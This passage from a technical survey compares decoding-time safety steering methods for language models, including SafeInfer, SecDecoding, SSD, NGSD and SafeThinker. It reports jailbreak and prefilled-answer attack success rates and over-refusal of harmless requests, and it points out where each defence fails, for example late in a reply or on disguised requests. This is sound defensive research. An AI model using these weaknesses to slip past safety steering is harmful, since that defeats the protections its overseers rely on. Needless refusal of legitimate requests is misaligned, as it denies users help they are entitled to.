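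Ordinary safety training still has this problem. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a common method, trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a version that changes the order of training. It measures how strongly each suppresses the tokens of 200 unsafe answers. Between token positions 20 and 100, the average suppression across three models was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the new order. The models trained in the new order also resisted supplied openings better. They might make good safe models for steering, since more of their difference from an unsafe model would remain deep in an answer, but the experiment did not test that.

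Training a model to recover does not stop every attack. One automated attack still succeeded against Qi and colleagues' retrained model in 18.4 per cent of HEx-PHI cases, down from 36.5 per cent. Prateek Mittal, one of the researchers, says in Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deeper alignment is necessary but not sufficient for more robust defences.

Comparing output probabilities may also miss information that the target model already has. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that harmful answers become easier to recognise from a model's internal state as they grow longer. But the signal is clear mainly when the researchers insert the special tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn, and it is much weaker at the ordinary words of the answer. A model can thus contain good evidence that an answer is harmful while its next-token predictions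 still continue that answer.

### SafeInfer: subtracting an unsafe model throughout

*SafeInfer* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2024) steers every token. It first changes the target model's internal state. To do this, it averages the activity of selected parts of the network over about 100 prompts, each with ten harmful questions and safe answers, and adds the resulting vector at the ninth layer during generation.

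The second step uses an unsafe model, made by fine-tuning a model of the same family on about 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. Shallow alignment takes very little training to undo. In a similar experiment on the Llama 2 chat model, Qi and colleagues saw the attack success rate rise from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent within six training steps.

SafeInfer then forms Dekoninck and colleagues' union of the two models, taking the higher probability for each token and rescaling. This is the distribution that minimises the sum of its KL divergences from the two models, counting for each token only the model that gives it the higher probability. SafeInfer subtracts the union from the target model with a weight of 0.99. If the weights are divided by their sum, as in Dekoninck and colleagues' formula, the result is

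$$\tilde P(v) \propto P(v)\left(\frac{P(v)}{\max\bigl(P(v),\,P^-(v)\bigr)}\right)^{99}$$

where $P$ is the target model after the first step and $P^-$ is the unsafe model. Tokens that the target model rates at least as highly as the unsafe model keep their relative probabilities. All others face an exponent of 99, which is close to a ban. If the target model gives a token a probability of 0.50 and the unsafe model gives it 0.52, the token keeps only about a fiftieth of its weight. At 0.50 against 0.80, practically nothing remains.

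Banerjee and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge the replies. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses to plain requests from two of their six test sets, HEx-PHI and TechHazardQA (harmful requests about technology).

| Target model and method | HEx-PHI | TechHazardQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, unsteered | 49.1 | 43.0 |
| Llama 2, SafeDecoding | 6.4 | 9.1 |
| Llama 2, internal change only | 23.6 | 45.6 |
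| Llama 2, subtraction only | 5.5 | 8.9 |
| Llama 2, full SafeInfer | 3.6 | 6.1 |
| Mistral 7B, unsteered | 59.1 | 72.4 |
| Mistral 7B, subtraction only | 36.4 | 50.6 |
| Mistral 7B, full SafeInfer | 34.6 | 48.3 |

Most of the gain comes from subtracting the unsafe model. The internal change adds a little but is unreliable alone. On plain requests, subtracting throughout the reply does only slightly better than SafeDecoding, which steers only the first two tokens, as one would expect if the opening words determine whether the model refuses.

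SafeInfer has a clearer advantage under attack. Without steering, five kinds of attack on Llama 2 succeeded on 29 to 52 per cent of AdvBench requests. SafeDecoding reduced this to 5 to 13 per cent, and SafeInfer to 0 to 7 per cent. But the two methods also differ in their unsafe models and in how they combine predictions, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of SafeInfer's advantage comes from steering more tokens. An attack that supplied the start of an answer would have been the most informative test, but none of the five did this.

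Mistral's results are much worse than Llama 2's. Weak safety training can't fully explain this, because Vicuna's safety training is also weak, yet in the 2025 version of the paper Banerjee and colleagues reduced its rate of harmful answers on HEx-PHI from 72.1 to 10.2 per cent. Falcon's rate fell from 74.7 to 11.4 per cent.

The direction of SafeInfer's results is believable, but its percentages are not comparable with those of the other papers. In SafeInfer, Banerjee and colleagues found that the unsteered Llama 2 chat model responded harmfully to 49.1 per cent of HEx-PHI requests. For the same model and test set, Xu and colleagues found 2 per cent and Wang and colleagues found none. One likely reason is that Banerjee and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether a response contained anything ethically worrying, which is a broader question than whether it complied. Differences in the system prompt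 may also have contributed.

They also report that harmful responses on HarmEval, their own test set, fell from 21.6 to 1.1 per cent. This is weaker evidence than the other results, because the questions used in the safe demonstrations and in training the unsafe model also came from HarmEval.

### Penalising what the untuned model prefers

The most direct evidence for steering beyond the opening comes from Bach and colleagues, in work first released in November 2025. They steered the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, using the model without chat training as the unsafe model. At every step, they look for tokens to which the untuned model gives a higher probability than the chat model does. The new logit of such a token is

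$$z' = z - \alpha\,(z^- - z)$$

where $z$ is its logit under the chat model and $z^-$ its logit under the untuned one. Other tokens keep their logits. This is the unsafe-only formula from the section on the arithmetic, restricted to the tokens it would penalise, so no token gets a bonus merely because the untuned model dislikes it.

When the first four tokens of a harmful answer were supplied, steering cut the attack success rate from 47.5 to 0.2 per cent. Scores on most of nine general tests changed by about a percentage point or less. According to *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, the 2025 version of the paper, human judges scored harmfulness from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. Both success rates may therefore leave out partly harmful answers, but such a large fall is still strong evidence that steering can work after a harmful opening.

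Bach and colleagues also measured the KL divergence from the untuned model over the first 19 or so positions. With steering, it starts at about 10 and is still around 6 at the end, compared with 1.8 and 0.5 without steering. They take this as a sign that safe behaviour now extends further into the reply. The attack results support that reading, but the divergence adds little to them, because a method that makes the untuned model's preferred tokens less likely will almost inevitably move the output away from that model. Nonsense would also produce a high divergence, and Qi and colleagues warn that KL divergence does not show whether a change is towards safer or less safe text.

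It is also unclear what the penalty suppresses. The tokens that the untuned model most often favoured were punctuation, line breaks and the end-of-text token, rather than dangerous words. Early in a reply, it favoured about 45 tokens in harmful contexts and 30 in harmless ones, and later about 35 and 25. The contrast therefore reflects formatting and style as well as danger, and the penalty also acts on harmless replies. Discouraging the layout of a list of instructions may be enough to interrupt the list, but the experiment doesn't test this.

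When Bach and colleagues supplied the full openings from AdvBench instead of only four tokens, the unsteered Llama 3.1 model complied in 90.1 per cent of cases, nearly twice as often. They did not report a result for steering with the full openings. Because running two models for every token takes a lot of computation, they turned to a training method that penalises the same kind of tokens, which reduced the compliance rate to 14.8 per cent.

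## Can the divergence itself decide when and how strongly to steer?

The divergence between two models is a useful signal of danger in the first words of a reply and a weaker one after that. Methods that adjust steering based on divergence assume that if a safe model and another model make similar predictions, the request is probably harmless. If the predictions differ, one model may be about to refuse and the other to comply, so the method steers harder.

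Methods gate steering because a fixed strength tends to be either too weak or too damaging. Wang and colleagues, who developed Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding (SSD), first tried steering the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model with a small safe model at fixed strengths. Strengths high enough to stop harmful answers ruined the model's performance on mathematics, and lower ones left too many harmful answers.

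### SecDecoding: more disagreement, more steering

SecDecoding, by Wang and colleagues (a different team), measures how much two small models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters disagree. One of them has had extra safety training on only 36 harmful requests, answered with refusals, and 18 harmless ones. The small model itself wrote the answers to the harmless requests, so that training would change its behaviour on ordinary text as little as possible.

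SecDecoding adds the difference between the two small models' logits to the target model's, as DExperts does, but with a steering strength that changes at every token:

$$\alpha_t = \alpha_{\text{base}}\,\bigl(1 - e^{-\beta d_t}\bigr)\,e^{-\gamma (t-1)}$$

Here $t$ is the position of the token in the reply and $d_t$ measures the disagreement. The first factor sets a maximum, the second grows with disagreement, and the third shrinks as the reply gets longer. The experiments use $\alpha_{\text{base}} = 10$, $\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, which gives these strengths:

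| Disagreement $d$ | 1st token | 21st token | 101st token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.9 | 3.7 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 6.3 | 2.3 | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.006 |

These strengths are high enough that a strength of 10 multiplies a token's weight by about 1,000 when the safe model rates it twice as likely as the unsafe model does. The strength also rises steeply with disagreement. A disagreement of 0.1, on a scale that runs to 2, produces almost two thirds of the maximum strength. The method therefore relies on the two small models agreeing almost exactly on harmless requests.

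The divergence $d$ is the sum of absolute differences over a list of "safety tokens", counting only those with at least a minimum probability under one of the small models. The paper calls it a Wasserstein distance, but that measure depends on how far apart outcomes are, and the formula contains no distances between tokens. Most of the list consists of refusal words such as "Sorry" and "cannot". It also includes "Sure", "can" and the comma, and the software splits longer entries such as "As a language model" into separate tokens. Disagreement over a comma can therefore count as a sign of danger, and $d$ leaves out disagreement over any dangerous word that isn't on the list.

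When $\alpha$ falls below one in a million, SecDecoding ends and the target model continues alone. The third factor alone causes this after roughly 320 tokens. But it can happen much sooner, because $d$ is exactly zero at any token where no listed word reaches the minimum probability, for instance in the middle of a name. The paper describes this as a return to ordinary decoding, not as a pause. If the software works that way, one such token early in the reply would end the protection for the rest of it, including any harmful passage later on.

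### How well SecDecoding stops attacks

The table shows average attack success rates (%) across seven kinds of attack, most of them built from the same 50 harmful requests. Three of the four target models are "uncensored" versions, meaning other developers had removed much of their safety training.

| Target model | Unsteered | SafeDecoding | SecDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 68 | 13 | 1 |
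| Qwen2-72B, uncensored | 88 | 79 | 8 |
| Llama 3 8B, uncensored | 63 | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3 70B, uncensored | 90 | 71 | 12 |

On the uncensored large model, SecDecoding used a pair of tiny models to cut the attack success rate from about 90 per cent to about 10. SafeDecoding did badly on this model, perhaps because its safe copy was made from the uncensored model and there wasn't enough computing power to tune it thoroughly. On the other large model, the standard Qwen2-72B chat model, which already resisted most attacks, SecDecoding lowered the average success rate from 9 to 2 per cent.

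The test is lenient, however, because it relies on keyword matching and generates only 32 tokens per response. The steering strength can still be as high as 2.1 at the 32nd token, so the test doesn't cover most of the period after steering fades or ends.

SecDecoding also did much worse against a public collection of jailbreak prompts found online. Between 28 and 44 per cent of these attacks still succeeded, compared with 85 to 97 per cent without steering. On Qwen2-7B, SafeDecoding did better, with 18 per cent succeeding. The paper's "near-zero" attack success rates hold only for some attacks.

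The paper also reports that SecDecoding protected GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model available only through an online service, but this result is best ignored because it almost certainly contains a copying error. Twenty of the figures, covering the undefended model, two of the three competing defences and SecDecoding itself on all five attacks, are identical to those for Qwen2-7B.

### SSD: counting how often the small model's tokens survive

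SSD gets its signal from speculative decoding, which saves time by having a small model draft a few tokens that the large model then checks together. Wang and colleagues used TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, as the small model and trained it to stop partway through a harmful answer. It serves as the safe model, and the large target model takes the place of the unsafe one.

SSD checks each draft token against a combination of the two models' predictions. It divides the reply into groups of seven tokens and calculates the match ratio of each group:

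$$\text{match ratio} = \frac{\text{draft tokens that pass the check}}{7}$$

A high ratio means that the small model mostly agrees with the combination. The threshold starts at 0.6, so five matches out of seven (0.71) count as agreement and four (0.57) do not.

The ratio decides which tokens SSD may choose from:

- **Intersection**, the helpful mode, uses tokens that rank high in both models' predictions. If none of the target model's favourites are among them, SSD uses the target model's own list, so that the small model's lack of ability doesn't block a good answer.
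- **Union**, the cautious mode, uses the ten most likely tokens from each model. This lets in a refusal that the target model considers unlikely, which the intersection would leave out.

In both modes a token's score is $P + \alpha(P^+ - P)$, as in SafeDecoding. For Llama 2, $\alpha$ is 0.3 in the helpful mode and 0.8 in the cautious one. Because these values are below 1, the score is a weighted average, and the small model has 80 per cent of the weight in the cautious mode. The pseudocode in the SSD paper's appendix swaps the two modes by mistake, so the paper's text is the better guide for implementing the method.

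SSD works well against attacks that supply the opening of a harmful answer. With 20 supplied tokens, the attack success rate fell from 34.2 to 5.8 per cent on Llama 2 7B, from 32.4 to 5.5 per cent on Llama 2 13B and from 68.8 to 10.3 per cent on Vicuna. A language model judged these responses, so the figures don't depend on refusal phrases. Retraining the target model itself in the same way gave 4.5 per cent on Llama 2 7B, slightly better than SSD, and 26.7 per cent on Vicuna, considerably worse.

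Three other kinds of attack on Vicuna succeeded 8 to 18 per cent of the time under SSD and 0 to 4 per cent under SafeDecoding. SSD may do worse partly because it always begins in the helpful mode. It has no match ratio until it has written seven tokens, and those tokens matter most when the model writes its own opening. The SSD paper suggests another reason, that TinyLlama and Vicuna have very different conversational styles.

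### NGSD: waiting for disagreement to add up

In January and February 2026, two more teams built on the same idea. One of them, Shen and colleagues, calls its method Neuron Guided Safe Decoding, or NGSD. The "neuron" is a running total that leaks. At each token, NGSD measures half the sum of absolute differences between the target model and a small safe model, which gives a number $I_t$ from 0 to 1, and updates the total $v$:

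$$v \leftarrow \left(1 - \frac{1}{\tau}\right) v + I_t$$

When $v$ reaches a threshold, NGSD steers that one token and resets the total.

Suppose $\tau$ is 2, so half of the total leaks away at each step, and the threshold is 1. In the SafeDecoding example from the previous section, the target model gave "Sure", "I" and "As" probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the safe model gave them 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, so the disagreement $I$ is 0.7. If it stays at that level, the total goes from 0.7 to 1.05 and triggers steering at the second token. If the disagreement is a constant 0.4, the total rises through 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 towards 0.8 and never triggers steering. Steady disagreement triggers steering only if it is greater than the threshold divided by $\tau$.

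Because of the reset, NGSD steers only at intervals even when the models constantly disagree. In this example, it would steer every second token. NGSD therefore depends on a few well-placed tokens being enough to make the reply safe. Its safe model, like the one in SSD, has learned to break off harmful answers.

The running total decides when to steer, but the strength comes from a different signal. Before replying, the target model rates the request from 0 to 10 for severity ($S$), for how directly someone could act on the answer, for signs of evading safety rules and for how specific the target is. If $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the two highest of the last three ratings, the overall risk is

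$$r = \max\left(S,\ \frac{S}{2} + \frac{P_1 + P_2}{4}\right)$$

A request with a severity of 4 and other ratings of 8, 6 and 1 has a risk of 5.5. When the risk is above 5, $\alpha$ is 0.9 and the safe model largely determines the steered tokens. Otherwise, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the safe model can change a token only when the choice is close. An attack that disguises a request well enough to get a low rating therefore also weakens the steering, however much the two models disagree.

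Shen and colleagues tested NGSD and SSD with the same kind of small safe models. The table shows attack success rates in per cent with 20 supplied tokens, including the original SSD results for comparison.

| Target model | Test | Unsteered | SSD | NGSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | SSD paper, 2025 | 34.2 | 5.8 | |
| Llama 2 7B | NGSD paper, 2026 | 24.9 | 14.9 | 1.5 |
| Vicuna | SSD paper, 2025 | 68.8 | 10.3 | |
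| Vicuna | NGSD paper, 2026 | 67.3 | 32.1 | 3.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | NGSD paper, 2026 | 49.4 | 4.9 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | NGSD paper, 2026 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

NGSD clearly did best on the two older models. The two methods performed similarly on Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, and Qwen3 had little room to improve. The table also shows that such results are fragile, since SSD removed about five sixths of the successful attacks on Llama 2 7B in its developers' test but only two fifths in the repeat.

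Some of NGSD's lead may come from its rule of ending a reply within 128 tokens of a refusal, which doesn't depend on how much the models disagree. The rule is there because steered models sometimes keep repeating a refusal. In one example, SSD starts to comply, breaks off mid-sentence and then repeats the same refusal over and over. Shen and colleagues treat the rule as a matter of readability, but it would also cut off a reply that refused and later went back to complying.

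They also compared the leaky total with an ordinary moving average as the gate for Vicuna, without the risk ratings and with $\alpha$ fixed at 0.75. At a threshold of 1, three kinds of attack succeeded 72 to 96 per cent of the time with the moving average and 2 to 8 per cent with the leaky total. They conclude that the leaky total is much less sensitive to the threshold. But a standard moving average is the same running total divided by $\tau$, apart from the reset. It can't rise above the largest disagreement it averages, so a threshold of 1 practically switches it off. At a threshold of 0.5, the attacks succeeded 0 to 14 per cent of the time with the moving average and 0 to 2 per cent with the leaky total, so the leaky total's advantage was much smaller.

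The choice of distance seems to matter even less. Replacing the absolute differences with the Jensen–Shannon divergence or cosine similarity changed the success rates by at most four percentage points.

### SafeThinker: handing the decision to the safe model

SafeThinker, by Fang and colleagues, uses disagreement only for doubtful requests. A small classifier attached to the target model's last layer first estimates how likely the request is to be harmful. Clearly harmful requests get a fixed refusal, while the safe model, a copy of the target model that has learned to break off harmful answers, writes the whole reply to clearly harmless ones.

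For everything in between, SafeThinker compares the target model with the safe copy during the first two tokens. It uses the cosine similarity of their probabilities over a set of shared likely tokens:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\sum_v P(v)\,P^+(v)}{\sqrt{\sum_v P(v)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_v P^+(v)^2}}$$

The result is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no token in common. If it is below 0.2, SafeThinker chooses the token from the safe copy's probabilities alone. Otherwise, it blends the two sets of probabilities, with a weight of 0.8 on the safe copy.

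In the example with "Sure", "I" and "As", the similarity is about 0.28, which is high enough for blending even though one model is about to comply and the other to refuse. The blend gives "Sure" 0.24, "I" 0.58 and "As" 0.18, so it still favours refusal. Nearly all the protection comes from the heavy weight on the safe copy, which probably explains why the threshold hardly matters. Attacks with 10 supplied tokens succeeded 3.9 per cent of the time with a threshold of 0, which turns the takeover off, and 2.1 per cent of the time at the chosen threshold of 0.2. The differences were smaller for other attacks.

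On Llama 3 8B, SafeThinker cut the success rate of attacks that supply the opening tokens from 81.5 to 3.3 per cent with 10 tokens, from 78.8 to 5.5 per cent with 20, and from 68.5 to 4.5 per cent with 40. The safe copy alone cut it to 0.6 per cent at all three lengths, but one of the other attacks succeeded against the safe copy 6.6 per cent of the time and never succeeded against the full system. On a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, the full system was less effective against supplied openings, cutting their success rate from about 32 per cent to between 11.5 and 13.6 per cent.

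When every request went through the two-token blend, attacks that supplied the opening of a harmful answer succeeded 5.8 to 7.9 per cent of the time on Llama 3 8B. This qualifies SafeDecoding's conclusion that steering two tokens is useless once a harmful answer has begun. Two tokens can be enough if the safe model has learned to break off at that point, presumably because the target model then continues the refusal. But the result isn't robust. When Shen and colleagues gave SafeDecoding a safe model trained this way, the success rate with 20 supplied tokens fell from 24.9 to 7.3 per cent on Llama 2 7B, but only from 49.4 to 44.6 per cent on Llama 3.1 8B.

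The classifier often rates attacks that use supplied openings as harmless. When Fang and colleagues let the ordinary target model answer the requests the classifier had rated harmless, 38 to 43 per cent of these attacks succeeded.

### When agreement and disagreement mislead

| Method | Models it compares | Signal | How long it can steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecDecoding | Small safe and small unsafe model | Absolute differences on listed tokens | Fades, ends by about token 320 |
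| SSD | Small safe model and its combination with the target model | Match ratio over seven tokens | Whole reply |
| NGSD | Small safe model and target model | Leaky total of absolute differences | Whole reply |
| SafeThinker | Safe copy and target model | Cosine similarity | First two tokens |

If the small safe model fails to detect a disguised dangerous request, its predictions match those of the model it is supposed to correct, and steering stays off. The SecDecoding paper identifies this as the method's main limitation. A weak safe model can also trigger steering when it isn't needed. For example, TinyLlama is very poor at mathematics, so its predictions may differ from a large model's at the next step of a harmless calculation. SecDecoding and SafeThinker largely avoid these false alarms by comparing models of equal size, while SSD and NGSD can't distinguish a difference in caution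 from a difference in ability.

The SSD paper shows that match ratios are clearly higher for school mathematics problems than for harmful requests, especially early in the reply. This is encouraging, but those two groups are easy to tell apart. Harmless questions that sound dangerous are a harder test of whether the gate responds to risk.

**Different ways of refusing.** Two models can disagree completely about the next word when both are about to refuse. Suppose the target model has only two candidates, "I" (the start of "I cannot") with a probability of 0.6 and "Sure" with 0.4. The small unsafe model gives "I", "Sure" and "Sorry" probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, while the small safe model gives them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The ratio of safe to unsafe probability is then 0.25 for "I" and 0.4 for "Sure". "Sorry" should gain, but it isn't among the target model's candidates. The disagreement triggers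 steering, which turns a likely refusal into a likely answer by raising "Sure" from 0.4 to 0.52 at a strength of 1 and making it almost certain at 10.

SecDecoding reports something similar when a pair of small Llama models is used to steer Qwen2 models, but describes it as uncommon, and the results support this. Over the same seven attacks, the average success rate with the Llama pair was about 3 per cent on the 7-billion-parameter model and 5 per cent on the 72-billion-parameter one, compared with 1 and 8 per cent with the Qwen pair.

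**Harm that appears late.** The two models tend to disagree less as a reply goes on, even if the reply is harmful. Qi and colleagues found this when comparing chat models with their untuned versions on harmful answers, and Wang and colleagues found that SSD's two models also behave more alike as the reply gets longer. A disagreement threshold that suits the opening words may therefore miss harm later on. SecDecoding interprets the falling disagreement between its two small models as a sign that steering has made the text safe. It could equally mean that both models are just continuing the earlier text, whether or not it is safe.

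Several of the methods are also designed to intervene less as a response goes on. SecDecoding's steering strength halves about every 14 tokens. To protect the quality of harmless answers, SSD lowers its threshold by 0.1 after each group of seven tokens in which the mode stays the same. After 42 tokens in the helpful mode, the threshold is zero, and only a group in which every draft token failed could still trigger the cautious mode. NGSD keeps the same threshold throughout, so in principle it is the best suited to handling harm that appears late in a response, but Shen and colleagues acknowledge that its effectiveness in longer, more open-ended use is unclear.

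### Signals other than disagreement

A gate can also check for harm directly. *SafeSpec* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small classifier to score safety from the target model's internal state at the end of each segment of the reply, usually a line. If the score is too low, SafeSpec deletes the segment, inserts a reminder to check for harm and has a small model draft several alternatives, from which it keeps the safest. The check is equally strict however long the reply gets. If each draft independently has a 20 per cent chance of being safe, eight drafts have an 83 per cent chance of including at least one safe option. In its own tests, SafeSpec reduced attack success on Qwen3-32B by 15 per cent. Its weak point is the classifier, which learned from labels written by another safety model and may share that model's blind spots.

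Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, object that most existing steering methods put no limit on how often they interfere with replies that would have been safe anyway. They propose to estimate, for each candidate token, the probability that the finished reply will be safe if the target model continues from there, and to remove the tokens for which it is below a threshold $c$. If the estimates are exact and the target model's replies to a request are safe with probability $p$, the share of safe replies that the filter disturbs is at most

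$$\frac{c}{1-c} \cdot \frac{1-p}{p}$$

Suppose that 980 of 1,000 replies are safe, 20 are unsafe, and the threshold is 0.2. Among the replies that at some point have less than a 20 per cent chance of ending safely, there is on average at most one safe reply for every four unsafe ones. Since there are only 20 unsafe replies, the filter disturbs on average at most five safe ones, or about 0.5 per cent of the 980. In practice, a trained classifier estimates these chances and makes errors, so Einbinder and colleagues choose the threshold by counting false alarms on a separate set of safe replies. The same kind of calibration should work for a gate based on disagreement, and it would give developers a better reason for choosing 0.6 or 0.2 than trial and error.

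## What happens to harmless requests and harmless text?

Steering usually worsens answers to everyday questions only slightly, but it can do more damage on mathematics and on harmless requests that sound dangerous. It can also suppress harmless ways of speaking if the training data links them with abuse. The damage depends heavily on the safe model, which is one reason tests of the same method have reached very different conclusions.

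### How steering spoils a harmless reply

A safe model is often too cautious. Xu and colleagues, who developed SafeDecoding, tested their safe copy of Vicuna on its own with MT-Bench, a set of writing, reasoning and coding tasks graded from 1 to 10. It scored 3.46, compared with 6.70 for ordinary Vicuna, because it refused many harmless requests.

Steering can make this caution worse. Suppose a user asks how to kill a frozen computer program. The target model starts its reply with "To" with probability 0.7 and with "I" (the start of "I cannot") with probability 0.3. The safe copy gives them 0.6 and 0.4. SafeDecoding's score (three times the safe copy's probability minus twice the target model's) is 0.4 for "To" and 0.6 for "I", so the steered model refuses, even though the target model and the safe copy were each more likely to answer.

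A small safe model can also change a more capable target model's output on matters unrelated to safety. In its helpful mode, SSD gives the small model 30 per cent of the weight. Suppose that during a calculation the target model gives the digit 7 a probability of 0.55 and the digit 9 a probability of 0.4, while the small model gives them 0.1 and 0.8. The weighted averages are 0.415 and 0.52, so SSD outputs 9. This can happen only when the target model does not strongly favour one token, but a long calculation has many steps, and one wrong digit can make the final answer wrong.

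### Three verdicts on SafeDecoding

SafeDecoding reports small losses, while two other teams found much larger ones. Just-Eval in the table is a set of everyday instructions, and a language model grades each answer from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including helpfulness and depth.

| Paper | Test | Target model | Unsteered | SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDecoding | MT-Bench | Vicuna | 6.70 | 6.63 |
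| SafeDecoding | MT-Bench | Llama 2 7B | 6.38 | 6.07 |
| SafeDecoding | Just-Eval average | Llama 2 7B | 4.45 | 4.32 |
| SSD | XSTest refusals, model as judge | Llama 2 7B | 20.0% | 28.4% |
| SSD | XSTest refusals, phrase matching | Llama 2 7B | 26.8% | 65.6% |
| SecDecoding | Just-Eval average | Qwen2-7B | 4.34 | 3.92 |
| SecDecoding | Just-Eval average | Llama 3 8B, uncensored | 4.36 | 2.74 |

The first two papers mostly measured different things, so they contradict each other less than it seems. MT-Bench and Just-Eval consist of ordinary tasks, with little in them to make a safe copy refuse, while XSTest's harmless requests look dangerous. Wang and colleagues, who developed SSD, also ran Just-Eval on Llama 2 7B and found that SafeDecoding lowered the helpfulness rating from 4.15 to 3.87. The SafeDecoding paper had reported almost the same fall, from 4.15 to 3.93.

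The figures of 28.4 and 65.6 per cent differ because they come from different ways of counting refusals. Across XSTest's 250 harmless requests, the judge counted 71 refusals and phrase matching counted 164, so at least 93 replies contained a refusal phrase but were not refusals by the judge's count. The phrase list in SafeDecoding's own tests includes "As an AI", "I'm just" and "I do not", and a reply can begin with one of these and still answer the question. The judge's figure, 21 more refusals in 250 borderline requests, is probably closer to what users would experience. Phrase matching exaggerates over-refusal here, and it can exaggerate safety under attack for the same reason.

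The collapse on Llama 3 is harder to compare with the other results because Wang and colleagues (SecDecoding) changed several things at once. They steered four tokens instead of two, did little tuning because they lacked computing power, and used an uncensored model. The steered model averaged 2.74, lower even than the 3.20 that the safe copy of Vicuna scored alone, so it was probably refusing a large share of everyday requests. Four tokens are nearly enough to write "I'm sorry, but", which leaves the target model little chance to return to a helpful answer. If it was refusing that often, SafeDecoding's 3 per cent attack success rate on this model is much less impressive.

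Qwen2-7B is a fairer test because it still had its safety training. It lost 0.42 points, about three times the loss that SafeDecoding reported on Llama 2, so the same settings may not be equally harmless on another model.

### What the gated methods cost

SecDecoding, which steers more strongly when the outputs of its two small models differ, does less damage. The table gives scores without and with steering. MMLU and TruthfulQA are multiple-choice tests with scores in per cent. The questions in TruthfulQA invite answers based on common misconceptions.

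| Target model | Just-Eval | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 4.34 → 4.32 | 64.0 → 64.3 | 57.5 → 56.8 |
| Qwen2-72B | 4.53 → 4.50 | 80.2 → 79.9 | 77.2 → 74.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, uncensored | 4.36 → 4.20 | 64.3 → 63.6 | 51.9 → 43.2 |
| Llama 3 70B, uncensored | 4.68 → 4.35 | 81.1 → 79.6 | 66.2 → 54.4 |

The paper lists a Just-Eval average of 3.795 for the steered Llama 3 8B, but the five ratings beside it average 4.20. The printed average looks like a mistake that understates the steered model's score.

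The Qwen2 models lose almost nothing, but the Llama 3 models lose 9 and 12 points on TruthfulQA. Perhaps questions about myths and misconceptions sound sensitive enough to make the two small Llama models' outputs differ. The larger Llama 3 model also gives shallower answers, with its depth rating falling from 4.45 to 3.77.

The multiple-choice scores are hard to interpret because they come from a single token. SecDecoding's evaluation used only the probabilities for the first token of each reply and took the most probable option letter as the answer. A model that was about to begin with "The" and name its choice later was still scored on those probabilities, which may not reflect the model's knowledge. When the prompt included a reminder to be responsible, the MMLU score of Llama 3 8B fell from 64.3 to 37.6, although its Just-Eval average rose to 4.56. The reminder can hardly have erased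 that much knowledge. SafeDecoding's MMLU score of 23.4 on the same model, slightly worse than guessing among four options, may be partly due to the same problem. The Just-Eval ratings cover whole answers and are better evidence of what a user would notice. None of these tests uses harmless requests that sound dangerous, so they don't show how SecDecoding affects over-refusal.

On XSTest, SSD raised Llama 2 7B's false refusal rate only from 20.0 to 20.8 per cent according to the judge, and from 26.8 to 30.4 per cent by phrase matching. Retraining the target model to break off harmful answers raised the judge's figure to 29.6 per cent, so on this model a small helper with a gate added far fewer false refusals than retraining did.

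SSD's weak point is mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the score of Llama 2 13B fell from 32.3 to 26.5, a loss of nearly a fifth. Llama 2 7B fell from 15.9 to 13.7 and Vicuna from 24.6 to 22.4. The larger model may have lost more because TinyLlama, SSD's small model, sometimes overrides a model that is better at mathematics. But the small model's weaker ability can't be the whole explanation, since SafeDecoding lowered Vicuna's score from 24.6 to 15.5 by steering two tokens with a safe copy of equal size. The way an answer opens may affect whether the model works through the problem step by step. According to the SSD paper, its scores use ROUGE-1, which counts the words an answer shares with a reference solution, so they may partly reflect changes in wording.

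### Adding or subtracting refusals case by case

Another team, Qi, Lyu and colleagues, got much worse results for SSD on one of the three newer models they tested in *Please refuse to answer me!* (April 2026). SSD raised the share of harmless XSTest requests that Llama 3 8B refused from 5.2 to 49.6 per cent, but made almost no difference on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B. The team had to train small safe models for Gemma 2 and Qwen3 because SSD's developers had not released any, so each target model was paired with a different safe model. The most likely explanation seems to be that Llama 3's safe model was over-cautious.

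Their own method, Adaptive Contrastive Decoding or AdaCD, is designed to reduce over-refusal without making the model less safe. It needs no second model and no training. The target model processes each request twice, once normally and once with the system prompt "Please refuse to answer me!". If $z$ and $z^r$ are the logits without and with this prompt, AdaCD calculates

$$\Delta P = \text{softmax}(z^r - z)$$

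which gives high probabilities to the tokens that the prompt favours most, mainly the opening words of refusals. It then scores each token by

$$P^r(v) \pm 4.5\,\Delta P(v)$$

where $P^r$ is the probability with the refusal prompt. A plus makes refusal more likely and a minus makes it less likely. AdaCD does this only for the opening tokens, and it excludes very improbable ones.

The sign is a plus only if two conditions hold; otherwise AdaCD subtracts. First, the most likely token with the refusal prompt must also rank first without it, because the paper requires 1 divided by the token's rank to be at least 0.9. Second, the model must be confident enough without the prompt that its highest probability is at least 0.9 times its highest probability with the prompt.

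The second condition covers requests that the model would refuse only hesitantly. Qwen3-8B was asked about killing an opponent in a video game and gave "I", the start of a refusal, a probability of 61 per cent. "Kill" and "Sure", which would start an answer, had 0.9 and 0.4 per cent. Even if the refusal prompt also favours "I", 61 per cent is too low for a plus unless the model is almost as unsure with that prompt. After the subtraction, "Kill" had a probability of 90 per cent and "Sure" had nearly all the rest.

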